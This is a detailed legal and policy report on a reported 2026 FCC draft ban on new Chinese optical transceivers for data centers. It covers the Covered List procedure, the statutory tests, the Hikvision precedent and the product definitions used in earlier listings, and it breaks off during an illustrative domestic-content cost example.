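# The Legal Authorities and Precedents Behind the 2026 US Draft Ban on Chinese Data-Center Devices

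## What the draft would ban and what kind of law it needs

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, the small modules at the ends of the fiber-optic cables that link machines inside data centers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications and devices that emit radio-frequency energy, was handling the work. Since December 2025, the FCC had closed the US market to new foreign-made models of drones, consumer routers, power inverters and robots, with some exemptions. The draft would apply the same method to transceivers, which AI data centers use in very large numbers. Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of 2026. Whether it would be lawful depends on which legal power they use and how carefully they use it.

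### How a transceiver works, and what officials fear

Computer chips work with electrical signals, which fade within a few meters of copper wire at the speeds data centers need. Light in a glass fiber goes much farther. An optical transceiver converts electrical signals into light and back. It is a module roughly the size of a finger that a technician plugs into a port on a server or network switch, with a fiber attached to its outer end. The module uses the outgoing electrical signal to vary the light of a small laser. At the far end of the fiber, a second module detects the light with a sensor, turns it back into an electrical signal and passes the data on. The modules are called transceivers because each one both transmits and receives.

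AI developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange partial results before continuing. A slow or missing link leaves expensive processors idle. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, says transceivers were once commodity parts but now limit the growth of AI clusters. A few manufacturers make most of the high-speed modules, which carry 400 or 800 gigabits per second, or 1.6 terabits in the newest modules.

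According to Reuters, officials fear that Chinese companies could use equipment inside American data centers to steal information, plant malware or knock services offline. The module attracts suspicion because all the traffic on a link passes through it, and a modern module typically holds a signal-processing chip and firmware, the built-in software that runs it. A hostile manufacturer could in principle ship firmware that fails on command. Stealing data looks harder, because the module would have to pick useful data out of an enormous stream, which the operator may have encrypted, and then send it out of the building.

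There is little public evidence for these concerns. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", but Reuters reported no incident to support this. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, found that analysts and consultants agreed the concern was valid, if "hypothetical at the moment", but disagreed about how seriously customers should take it. Fusion Worldwide, which sells electronic components and so has a stake, wrote that nobody had publicly reported a confirmed case of data access involving a Chinese transceiver supplier.

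Some officials have a separate worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers. Reuters described China hawks in the administration who want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, the Chinese telecom company whose equipment was so deeply embedded in US networks that removing it was slow, expensive and incomplete. *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that two Chinese firms, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers. The argument about dependence doesn't require hidden malware, but it does require an explanation of why reliance on a supplier is a security risk, which would belong in the written finding behind any ban.

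### What the sources told reporters

Everything public about the draft's contents comes from anonymous sources. Reuters cited four of them in its August 4, 2026 story, which Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) and Aaj TV's *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026) reprinted. The sources said that the FCC was working on a measure to bar imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, that officials hoped to publish it that year, and that it would take effect on publication. They also stressed that the FCC could still modify or shelve it. Neither the White House nor the FCC answered Reuters's requests for comment.

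Three of the four added that the FCC would ban imports of all new transceiver models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as it had done with drones, routers, robots and inverters. The operative text might therefore not mention China, even though the measure is widely called a ban on Chinese devices.

In POLITICO's *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, Hendel and Desrochers (2026) cited their own sources, three industry officials who said the administration was weighing an import ban and might add transceivers to a national security list of foreign companies and equipment. That list is the FCC's Covered List, which identifies communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable national security risk. The POLITICO account supports Reuters on the main point, but its sources came from industry, and some of them may also have talked to Reuters.

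Shares in three US transceiver makers, Lumentum, Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics, rose 7, 11 and 18 percent respectively on the news. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed its interests.

### New models of one component

According to the August reports, the draft would ban only new models of a single component. The United States does not already ban Chinese data-center hardware in general. The draft, as the sources described it, would not cover servers, cooling units or power supplies from China, although another restriction may apply to a particular product.

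"New" has a technical meaning here. Most electronic devices need an FCC clearance, called an equipment authorization, before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Once the FCC puts a product on the Covered List, it stops granting authorizations for it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that companies may keep importing and selling a device authorized before the listing, but cannot get the fresh authorization that any new model or variant needs. If the draft follows that pattern, a cloud company could keep buying a Chinese module that was already authorized, but not the next generation. The FCC would have to use a separate, existing procedure to cut off older models.

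The FCC used that procedure in June 2026, and the result probably added to the confusion. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described the FCC's June 26 action as a bar on importing all equipment from firms on the Covered List, including older models. The action's official title, as cited in *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), limits the prohibition to previously authorized equipment that the FCC had listed in 2024 or earlier. That includes equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE, but not transceivers as a category, which the FCC had not listed.

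A separate, similar-sounding list adds to the confusion. In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, added Innolight to its annual list of "Chinese military companies", which Congress requires under Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg had recommended eight firms for the list in October 2025, including Innolight and Eoptolink, the Foundation for American Innovation reported a few weeks before the listing. Reuters called the list a possible sign of tougher action to come, but it does not keep a company's products out of the country.

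Chinese commentators showed the same confusion. *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026; roughly, "Many readings of the US 'optical module ban' confuse several concepts"), a commentary from the news site Guancha, complained that even institutional analysts were mixing up the Covered List, government purchasing rules, product origin and FCC certification.

### Industry's objections, and where the draft stood in December

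Within weeks of the August story, companies were lobbying against the measure. Reuters reported in November that Microsoft and a few other firms had met staff of the National Security Council and the White House's science and technology office to warn about supply (*Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*, reprinted by AsiaOne, 2026). Microsoft declined to comment. The research company Cleanview counted 35 US data centers that Microsoft had under construction and another 134 that it had planned.

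The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies, asked the FCC in an August 13 letter to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the list. ITI's general counsel, John Miller, told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt data center construction. He said many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. Some data centers need millions of transceivers.

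Miller speaks for the buyers, and a ban confined to new models would not idle chips that existing modules can connect. But supply is a real problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, put the Chinese share of global supply at two-thirds. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors a tougher line, conceded that Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors.

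The House Select Committee on China, under its Republican chairman John Moolenaar, pushed the other way, urging the FCC to "move forward". The draft seems to have been unsettled in the autumn. Two of Reuters's sources said officials were considering a threshold that would cover only modules carrying 3.2 terabits per second, which manufacturers do not expect to make in volume until 2028.

*The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found that the FCC had published nothing about the draft ban as of September 2. Reuters found in November that the agency had still not addressed the issue publicly. News coverage through early December 2026 does not report a published measure, so on the available evidence the ban remained a draft, with under a month left for officials to meet their own target. Readers can confirm this on the Covered List, which gives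 the date of every entry. A month without a new entry is weak evidence that the next month will have none, because the FCC usually updates the list on the business day after it receives a security finding and need not give any warning.

### Statutes, orders, rules and notices

That speed is possible because the draft would build on some existing US restrictions on foreign technology, so officials would not have to write an entirely new law. Such restrictions take several legal forms.

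Two statutes, or acts of Congress, matter most here. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (the Secure Networks Act), in force since March 2020, required the FCC to create and maintain the Covered List. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required it to stop authorizing equipment on that list. An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, so an importer who wants to fight a ban will start by reading these statutes closely.

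An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct officials to use powers they have under the Constitution or a statute, but it cannot create new powers. National Law Review cites the example of Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, which authorized the secretary of commerce to prohibit transactions in information and communications technology that pose undue risks to national security or critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department built a supply-chain program on that order. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the department had shelved a measure against Chinese data-center equipment. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes the FCC's recent listings as a policy shift in which the administration now uses the Covered List in place of the Commerce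 program.

Agencies also make rules, which bind the public much as a statute does. The usual procedure is slow because the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, and then issues a final version that responds to them. On August 7, 2026, the FCC published such a proposal to reorganize the Covered List around where equipment is made, and gave the public until September 8 to comment. In an earlier proposal, which PolicyRisk summarizes, the FCC asked, without imposing a ban, whether it should refuse to authorize equipment containing certain parts, including optical transceivers, especially if a company on the Covered List or under a foreign adversary's control had made those parts.

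A public notice is a much lesser document, an announcement by agency staff, but the recent bans took this form. In its notice of July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to the Covered List and attached the security findings that a White House-convened panel had issued the day before. The notice had force because Congress had ordered the FCC to list whatever an authorized security body found to be an unacceptable risk, and an FCC rule already denied authorization to anything on the list. Once staff added the devices, the rule barred them from authorization.

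A transceiver ban in the same form would therefore need a finding and a notice, but no vote in Congress, new executive order or new round of public comment. The FCC is traditionally independent of the White House, which might once have slowed the process. In June 2026, however, the Supreme Court backed President Trump's firing of a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, a ruling that Reuters described as expanding the president's power over certain regulatory agencies.

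### Keeping products out, refusing to buy them, and refusing to sell

Restrictions on Chinese technology also differ in whom they bind. Suppose a private cloud company in Virginia wants to buy a new transceiver model from Innolight.

A market-access restriction keeps a product out of the country, which prevents any customer there from buying it. The Covered List works this way through equipment authorization, and the August reports describe a ban of this type.

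A procurement restriction applies to the government as a customer, and sometimes to the companies that sell to it. Section 889 of the defense law Congress passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from buying or using certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and limits their dealings with contractors that use it. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems. Under that bill, the company in Virginia could still have bought its modules for ordinary commercial business.

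Export controls work in the opposite direction, limiting what American companies may sell abroad. The best-known recent ones concern AI chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), for example, wrote to the Commerce Department about how much computing power chip controls should allow China to acquire. The Entity List is also an export control. It is a Commerce Department list of foreign parties that need a license to receive US technology. Adding Innolight to it could hurt the company's production by cutting off its supply of American components, but would not in itself ban imports of its finished transceivers.

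### The four tasks

Whichever power officials choose, they have to complete four tasks before a ban on transceivers can hold.

The FCC cannot add equipment to the Covered List on its own initiative, as Arnold & Porter points out. A body that Congress has named must first determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and no such determination on transceivers was public by early December.

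They also have to define the scope. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, said it was too early to call the proposal a comprehensive ban, since "Chinese" could refer to a manufacturer's nationality, its presence on the Covered List or the place of production. Schuman added that many non-Chinese suppliers build Chinese components into their own modules, so the wording will determine how far down the supply chain a buyer has to look.

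The ban also needs an enforcement mechanism, a practical way to stop a shipment or a sale. The FCC's mechanism is equipment authorization, which fits transceivers less obviously than it fit routers. A transceiver communicates by light, so the agency's authority over it comes from the radio-frequency energy that its circuits emit. Goel and colleagues write only that data-center hardware containing such devices could "theoretically" receive Covered List treatment.

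Finally, the government must be ready to defend the ban in court against companies with a lot of money at stake. Goel and colleagues consider Covered List decisions hard to overturn in court, partly because staff of an FCC bureau announce the listings. The agency has argued that a challenger must ask the full Commission to review the staff's decision before a court can hear the case.

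## Getting a device onto the FCC's Covered List

Section 2 of the Secure Networks Act, which lawyers also cite as section 1601 of *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, governs the first of those tasks, obtaining a security finding. It fills little more than a page. The FCC must put equipment on the Covered List if the equipment passes a test, and may not list anything that fails it. The test has four parts:

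1. The item is "communications equipment or service", a term the Act defines separately.
2. An "entity" produces or provides it.
3. A body other than the FCC has determined that it poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the security and safety of US persons.
4. It is capable of at least one of three kinds of harm.

The producer requirement looks easy to meet because every device has a maker, but lawyers dispute whether it lets the FCC list products by where they are made. Officials control the risk finding because they write it themselves. Transceivers fit less clearly within the definition of communications equipment and the capability requirement, which depend on what a transceiver is and does.

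### Why the FCC cannot act on its own judgment

The Act requires the FCC to rely "exclusively" on determinations of risk made outside the agency. After the Chinese drone maker DJI sued over the December 2025 drone listing, the FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) called this a "bifurcated scheme" in which security agencies or Congress decide what is dangerous and the FCC then has to list it.

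The FCC therefore cannot list a product based on its own engineers' distrust, or keep one off the list because a ban would be expensive. FCC staff wrote in the drone notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), that the agency has no discretion to leave the list unchanged once a finding meets the statutory conditions.

On that reading, the trade group ITI sent its August letter to the wrong agency, because the FCC must add transceivers to the list if it receives a valid finding, whatever the effect on data center construction. Microsoft's meetings with National Security Council staff were more likely to influence the outcome.

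The FCC's September 2026 authorization rules do not prevent optical transceivers from being added to the Covered List, so headlines about their omission from the rules were less reassuring than they seemed. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (roughly, "Chinese optical transceivers left out of US rules, to the relief of the AI data center industry"), reported that the FCC had finalized stricter authorization requirements for some equipment and had left transceivers out. Lee and Cheng (2026) drew the same conclusion in their headline, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. The FCC was free to omit transceivers because it writes its authorization rules itself, but a listing would begin with a finding from outside the FCC.

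### Four sources of a valid finding

The Act accepts findings from only four sources:

- An interagency body in the executive branch with "appropriate national security expertise". The Act gives the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with supply-chain risk in government purchasing, as an example.
- The Commerce Department, when it acts under Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order behind its supply-chain program.
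- Congress, through section 889 of the 2018 defense law. Any equipment that section 889 covers qualifies automatically.
- An "appropriate national security agency". The definitions in section 9 of the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019* limit this to the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency and the FBI.

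Section 889 does not name Innolight or Eoptolink, but it also covers telecommunications equipment from any company that the secretary of defense reasonably believes to be owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the Chinese government. The secretary must first consult the director of national intelligence or the FBI director. The administration could therefore try to use any of the four sources without a vote in Congress.

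The Pentagon is one of the five agencies, but its June 2026 listing of Innolight as a Chinese military company does not count as a determination under the Act. The FCC's rule, *§ 1.50001 Definitions* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online compilation of regulations, defines a determination as a finding that communications equipment or services pose an unacceptable risk. The military-companies list covers companies rather than equipment, and a different law governs it. Someone would still have to make a determination about the modules, or the secretary of defense would have to invoke section 889 against Innolight.

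Congress can force a listing decision by setting a deadline. Section 1709 of a defense law passed in December 2024 gave the security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from the drone makers DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway. Nothing in the August or November reporting suggested a similar deadline for transceivers, so the timing is up to the administration.

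### How a White House panel became the usual source

Findings used to come from established programs. Morgan Lewis names three: the Commerce Department's supply-chain office, the defense law, and Team Telecom, a committee of federal departments that reviews foreign participation in US telecommunications. The listings of drones in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and inverters and robots in July 2026 each relied instead on an interagency body that the White House had convened.

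The Act makes this easy because it sets few requirements for such a body. It defines an "executive branch interagency body" as an interagency body established in the executive branch, which is close to circular. Its only condition on membership is security expertise. It does not require a hearing, a vote, a published record or a chance for the affected companies to reply.

In practice the body works through the National Security Council. Goel and colleagues trace the procedure to NSPM-1, a presidential memorandum of January 2025, under which the council may convene a policy coordination committee of officials from the relevant departments. If the committee needs a higher decision, the matter goes to the Deputies Committee and then to the cabinet-level Principals Committee. The process can be quick and largely informal.

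The Covered List probably appeals to officials because a panel can reach a finding in a few meetings, which is faster than having a department write a rule. According to Morgan Lewis, the Commerce Department was still preparing its own rules on drones and on routers for small offices and homes when the FCC added those devices to the list. Commerce had also been working on rules for networking equipment in data centers.

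Informality creates legal risk, however. In comments on the router ban, the president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington research group, argued that the FCC's older method, which it used against Huawei and ZTE, was more precise and "better built to survive legal challenge". A challenger could also dispute whether the panel qualifies under the Act, which refers to a body "established" in the executive branch. That wording fits a standing council better than a group of officials called together for one decision.

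FCC staff seem to have anticipated doubts about the panel's authority. Their drone notice recorded that the panel included agencies the Act names individually and that several of them had concurred. Staff needed to show this because section 1709 required a finding by a security agency. It would also help them under the Act, because if the panel's authority is in doubt, a finding in which the Pentagon or Homeland Security concurred can arguably rest on that agency's own authority. It therefore matters whether a future finding on transceivers identifies the agencies that joined it.

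The content of the finding also matters, although the Act does not define "unacceptable risk". The drone finding cited surveillance, data theft and the possibility that a manufacturer could disable aircraft through software updates. It also included the argument that American drone companies could not meet wartime demand while relying on foreign parts. Officials worried about dependence on Innolight and Eoptolink could reuse that argument almost unchanged. It is less clear whether dependence would be enough without a technical threat, because the drone finding rested on both.

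### From finding to listing in one business day

The three recent findings took nearly the same amount of time to reach the Covered List. The dates come from the FCC's notices and, for routers, from *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons* (Reed, 2026).

| Foreign-made equipment | Date of finding | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | Sunday, December 21, 2025 | Monday, December 22, 2025 |
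| Consumer routers | Friday, March 20, 2026 | Monday, March 23, 2026 |
| Power inverters and advanced robots | Monday, July 27, 2026 | Tuesday, July 28, 2026 |

In each case the FCC acted on the next business day, though the Act allows more time. It requires the FCC to monitor findings and update the list "periodically", and even section 1709 allowed 30 days for the DJI equipment. This speed leaves the public no useful time between a finding and a listing. The FCC published the drone and inverter findings as attachments to the notices that implemented them, so companies learned of the finding and the listing together.

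The FCC must also remove equipment from the list if the responsible body reverses its finding, unless another valid finding supports the entry. Something similar happened with power inverters. A later notice from the FCC (2026) reported that the Department of War had cleared foreign-produced inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. The department reasoned that Congress and the president had treated those inverters as domestic products by making them eligible for the credit. This argument about industrial policy was enough to take products off a security list. Officials could narrow a transceiver ban in the same way, by sending the FCC another finding.

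### What a transceiver is capable of

Equipment can be added to the Covered List only if it has been found to pose a risk and is also capable of routing user traffic or making it visible, allowing someone to disrupt a provider's network remotely, or "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk".

**Routing or visibility.** This part of the test covers equipment that can route or redirect users' traffic, or that permits "visibility into any user data or packets". A router qualifies because it uses the address on each packet, a small labeled bundle of data, to determine where to send it next. An ordinary transceiver only converts signals between electrical and optical form, sending whatever arrives on one side out the other, so it does not route or redirect them.

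Whether a module permits visibility into user data is harder to decide. In a modern high-speed module, the signal-processing chip recovers the incoming stream as digital bits, so the user's data is present inside the module in a form that a computer could read. But an ordinary module can work without identifying where packets begin and end, and without storing the data. If the operator encrypts traffic in the server or the switch, the module handles only encrypted bits. Reading the data would take extra circuitry, which a hostile manufacturer could add. Specialist modules that inspect packets for network monitoring already exist, at lower speeds.

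The answer therefore depends on what "capable" means, which the Act does not define. If it refers to what a product can do as sold, most transceivers fail this part of the test. If it includes what a manufacturer could make the product do by altering its chips or firmware, many transceivers would pass, as would a lot of other electronics.

Transceivers fit the **remote disruption** criterion better. A module that stops working takes its link down, and thousands of modules failing together could take down a network. The "remotely" requirement is harder to meet, because a transceiver normally has no internet connection of its own and the operator manages it through the switch or server that holds it. An attacker would need a way to reach it, such as a corrupted firmware update or a trigger hidden in the traffic. A timer set at the factory would cause the same damage, but it is a stretch to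 call that remote disruption.

The network must also belong to "a provider of advanced communications service", which the Act defines as someone who provides that service to US customers. A cluster of AI chips training a model is not obviously such a network. The government's best answer is that the test concerns what the equipment can do, regardless of where a buyer installs it. A module that would fit a phone company's router is capable of disrupting the phone company's network, even if a cloud company buys it. That argument works for equipment sold to both kinds of company, but less well for equipment used only in AI data centers.

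**Other unacceptable risk** is the government's easiest route. The phrase repeats the standard the security body has already applied, so a finding of unacceptable risk may automatically satisfy the capability requirement. It is also the only one of the three that could cover dependence on Chinese supply, since dependence is not something a module does to a network.

The objection to this reading is that if every finding of unacceptable risk meets the requirement, Congress had no reason to mention routing or disruption. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant, so a judge might limit the phrase to technical dangers like the two listed before it. However, Congress used "otherwise", which is the normal way to write a catch-all.

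It is also unclear who decides whether equipment has the listed capabilities. The Act requires the FCC to rely exclusively on outside findings about risk, but it sets no such requirement for capability. A challenger could therefore argue that the FCC must examine capability itself and explain its conclusion. In the drone notice, staff addressed this problem by adding a note to the list that limits any category entry to equipment with one of the three capabilities. The note protects the entry from the charge that it includes harmless products, but it also leaves each manufacturer to work out whether its own product is covered. A transceiver maker could use the note to argue that a ban does not cover a simple module with no programmable chip, although the module might still fall under the catch-all.

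### Whether a transceiver is "communications equipment"

The definition of "communications equipment or service" is the harder obstacle. Section 9 of the Act limits the term to what is "essential to the provision of advanced communications service". The Act takes its definition of that service from a 1996 telecommunications law, and the FCC's rule follows it. The service must be fast, switched broadband that lets users send and receive voice, data, graphics and video. The rule adds a minimum speed of 200 kilobits per second in either direction, which is no obstacle because one 800-gigabit module carries four million times that.

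The case for including a module inside a private data center runs like this:

1. The Act covers equipment that is essential to providing broadband to users.
2. Broadband companies carry users' traffic over optical fiber, and those links cannot work without a transceiver at each end.
3. Much of what users send and receive travels to or from a data center, where the same kind of module carries it to the servers.
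4. The Act classifies equipment by what it is, and not by the building where a customer installs it.
5. Optical transceivers are therefore communications equipment, including those in a private AI cluster.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of email, video and chatbots, but less true of AI training, in which chips exchange partial results with one another and no user sends or receives anything. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which the Act does not settle.

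An opponent would first argue that the modules inside AI training clusters are not "essential" to broadband service, because a broadband company could keep serving every customer if all the clusters in the country shut down. The rest of the Act supports this argument. Its opening lines describe a law about federal subsidies for communications equipment and a program to pay for replacing dangerous equipment. The Act offers that money to broadband providers with 10 million or fewer customers, and it requires providers to report each year on any listed equipment they have obtained. None of these provisions mentions private data centers. An opponent could add that the fourth premise has no clear limit, because a great many electronic components are used somewhere in a broadband network.

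Limiting the ban to 3.2-terabit modules, as officials were considering in the autumn, would spare existing construction projects but could strengthen the objection. The first buyers of such modules are likely to be AI data centers, which would make it harder to argue that the banned products are the same ones broadband companies depend on.

The FCC responds with its own, much broader definition, which omits the word "essential". Under its rule, communications equipment is anything "used in fixed and mobile networks that provides advanced communication service", provided it includes or uses electronic components. A transceiver meets the electronics condition because it has a laser driver and a signal-processing chip. The FCC adopted the rule in December 2020, in an order published as *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021). Much of that order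 concerned removing suspect equipment from the networks of subsidized carriers, where "used in" and "essential to" would seldom lead to different results, but the difference matters a good deal for data centers.

Even this definition doesn't fully answer the objection, because the network must still provide broadband service. Large cloud companies run fiber between their data centers and sell connections to customers, so the government has a reasonable argument about modules on those routes. Its argument is weaker for modules that link processors within a single training cluster. To cover those, it must assume that equipment keeps its classification wherever it is used.

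Recent FCC listings partly support the government's case. The agency has listed robots and power inverters, which convert direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. Both have less to do with broadband than transceivers, which only move data, so if the definition covers inverters, it should easily cover transceivers. But an agency cannot enlarge a statute by repeatedly reading it broadly. DJI argued in its suit that the FCC had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026). The government can respond that Congress named DJI's equipment in section 1709, but it would have no such response for transceivers.

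### What the court accepted and rejected in Hikvision

On April 2, 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit declined to rule on the definition of communications equipment in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, in an opinion by Circuit Judge Pan (2024). Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers of security cameras, had challenged the FCC's November 2022 order that barred new authorizations for listed equipment. They argued that their cameras should never have been on the Covered List because a camera is not essential to broadband service and so is not communications equipment.

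The court left the cameras on the list because it found that Congress had ratified the list's contents, a reason that applies only to them. The FCC had published the first Covered List in March 2021, with both companies on it. That November, Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which ordered the FCC to stop authorizing equipment on the list. By then the FCC had named both companies in the proposal that the Act told it to complete, and a House committee memo had named them as targets. Pan concluded that Congress knew what it was ratifying, so it no longer mattered whether the FCC had misread the earlier law when it listed the cameras.

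The court clarified in a footnote that it was holding only that Congress had ratified the content of the list. It did not decide whether Congress had also ratified the interpretations the FCC used to compile the list, and it expressed no view on the companies' arguments about the FCC's authority under the Secure Networks Act.

That footnote matters a great deal for transceivers because a new entry cannot rely on the 2021 ratification, so a court would have to address the question that Pan avoided. The FCC could still argue that Congress approved its broad definition along with the list, since the definition already existed when Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act. The footnote leaves that argument open without endorsing it.

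The opinion would help the government defend a finding of risk. Pan wrote that any ambiguity should be resolved with deference to the executive branch's national security judgments, and quoted an earlier ruling that judges "cannot second-guess" the FCC on a threat from China. The opinion helps less with the meaning of "communications equipment", which is a question of law. Less than three months after the Hikvision decision, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must interpret statutes for themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because a law is ambiguous. A judge may still find the FCC's definition persuasive.

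In a second suit by Hikvision, the FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026) argued that the 2024 ruling also forecloses the company's claim that the FCC may consider only radio interference, not national security, when it authorizes equipment. A win for the FCC would help it enforce a transceiver ban, but would not establish that a transceiver belongs on the Covered List.

The companies did win one point in 2024. The ban on their cameras applied only to certain uses, including the surveillance of "critical infrastructure", which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions. The companies argued that this would cover coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners, and the FCC did not rebut them. At oral argument, the FCC's lawyer could not identify any infrastructure that the definition left out. The court found that the FCC had not explained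 why everything connected to an important sector was itself critical. It struck down the definition and sent it back to the agency, but left the rest of the ban in force.

The argument for covering private data centers has a similar weakness because it relies on their connection to broadband networks. A notice that listed transceivers on that basis would invite the same criticism unless it explained why the transceivers themselves are essential. The FCC also could not count on later guidance to fix a vague entry. In the Hikvision case, it suggested that the companies could ask for a ruling whenever they were unsure what the definition covered. Pan called that unworkable because the FCC had frozen their sales until they could show that they would comply with a standard nobody could state.

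## Deciding which transceivers count as banned

The officials who write a security finding also decide which products it covers. They can list a company, such as Huawei, and cover its equipment wherever the company makes it, or list a type of product and cover it based on where it is made, regardless of the maker. The FCC noted in its July 2026 order on component parts that every entry on the Covered List before December 2025 named a producer or provider. The later listings of drones, routers, inverters and robots were based on place of production, and Arnold & Porter expects each new action to extend that approach further into commercial technology.

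Reuters's sources expect the transceiver ban to follow the same model. Its drafters could therefore copy from four earlier definitions and from the corrections to the drone and inverter entries.

### Drones, routers, inverters and robots

The drone listing of December 2025 was the broadest. It covered every foreign-produced drone, as well as "critical components" and associated software. The components were data transmission devices, communications systems, flight controllers, ground control stations, navigation systems, sensors and cameras, batteries, and motors. The listing was motivated by fears of spying and remote shutdown, but its wording did not distinguish between children's toys and survey drones.

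The FCC began correcting its list within weeks. On January 7, 2026, after new findings from the Department of War, it exempted drones and parts that were on the Blue UAS Cleared List, the Pentagon's list of approved models, or that counted as domestic under federal purchasing rules. Both exemptions were due to end in January 2027, but officials later extended them to January 1, 2028. Foreign-made toy drones came off the FCC's list in the summer.

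FCC staff also had to define drone components. They limited the term to parts "designed and intended primarily" for drones, which excludes a general-purpose camera that someone could attach to one. That test would be hard to apply to transceivers. If officials listed modules intended primarily for data centers, a manufacturer could reply that the same module fits a phone company's router. The government would struggle to dispute this, because its best argument for calling a transceiver communications equipment relies on the same fact.

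Officials took their definition of routers from a federal technical report. It covers "consumer-grade networking devices" that are intended mainly for homes, can be installed by the customer, and forward data packets between networks. In a fact sheet published with the March 2026 listing, the FCC (2026) connected foreign-made routers to Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, hacking campaigns that US agencies attribute to China. According to Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up*, the attackers used compromised devices as hidden footholds and assembled them into botnets, or networks of hijacked machines. Nobody has reported anything comparable for transceivers, so officials would have less evidence to cite in a transceiver finding.

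Even with a borrowed definition, many people asked the FCC what counted as a router. FCC staff included mobile hotspots, home gateways that combine a modem with a router, and home routers that an internet provider's technician installs. They excluded phones with hotspot features, the terminals that connect a house to a fiber line, and all industrial, enterprise and military equipment. The router entry therefore does not cover the switches and routers inside data centers, whatever country they come from.

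The original inverter entry lasted 23 days. The July 2026 finding covered inverters with parts that allow remote communication or control through Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or a similar connection. Officials feared that an adversary could use them to interfere with the electricity supply. In August, the Department of War exempted inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit. It also rewrote the definition, according to the FCC's notice. The new definition adds wired connections such as Ethernet and inverters that are merely designed to accept a communications part, but it limits the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the utility grid. The department reasoned that a unit with no connection to the grid endangers only the local system around it.

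Robots had the most detailed definition from the start. In Morrison Foerster's summary, an advanced robotic device is a mobile, networked robot that weighs more than 4.4 pounds, navigates at least partly on its own, senses its surroundings and runs on software. The definition excludes connected vehicles, drones, medical devices, underwater vehicles and fixed industrial robots. The stated threat was the growing use of advanced robotic devices in defense and in guarding critical infrastructure. The August 20 Covered List shows no revision to this entry, although the entry was then less than a month old.

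The August inverter definition is probably the best model for transceivers, because it defines the banned products by the feature that makes them dangerous. Officials could, for example, cover only modules with a programmable chip or updatable firmware. They would also have to decide what counts as a transceiver. The market research company TrendForce, whose analysis I-Connect007 published, warned that the restrictions could extend to co-packaged optics, in which the manufacturer builds the optical parts into the switch instead of supplying a plug-in module. To include co-packaged optics, officials would need a definition that goes beyond plug-in modules, but covering every device that converts electrical signals to light would also ban a lot of ordinary telecom equipment.

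### What makes a product foreign

The usual test for "foreign-produced" comes from federal procurement rules. A product is foreign unless it is a "domestic end product", which means it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75 percent for items delivered from 2029 onward.

Suppose an American company assembles a transceiver in Texas from $500 worth of parts. The figures are invented.

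| Component | Cost | Where it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers and light detectors | $180 | United States |
| Signal-processing chip | $150 | Taiwan |
| Circuit board and other electronics | $110 | United States |
| Lenses, fiber connectors and housing | $60 | China |

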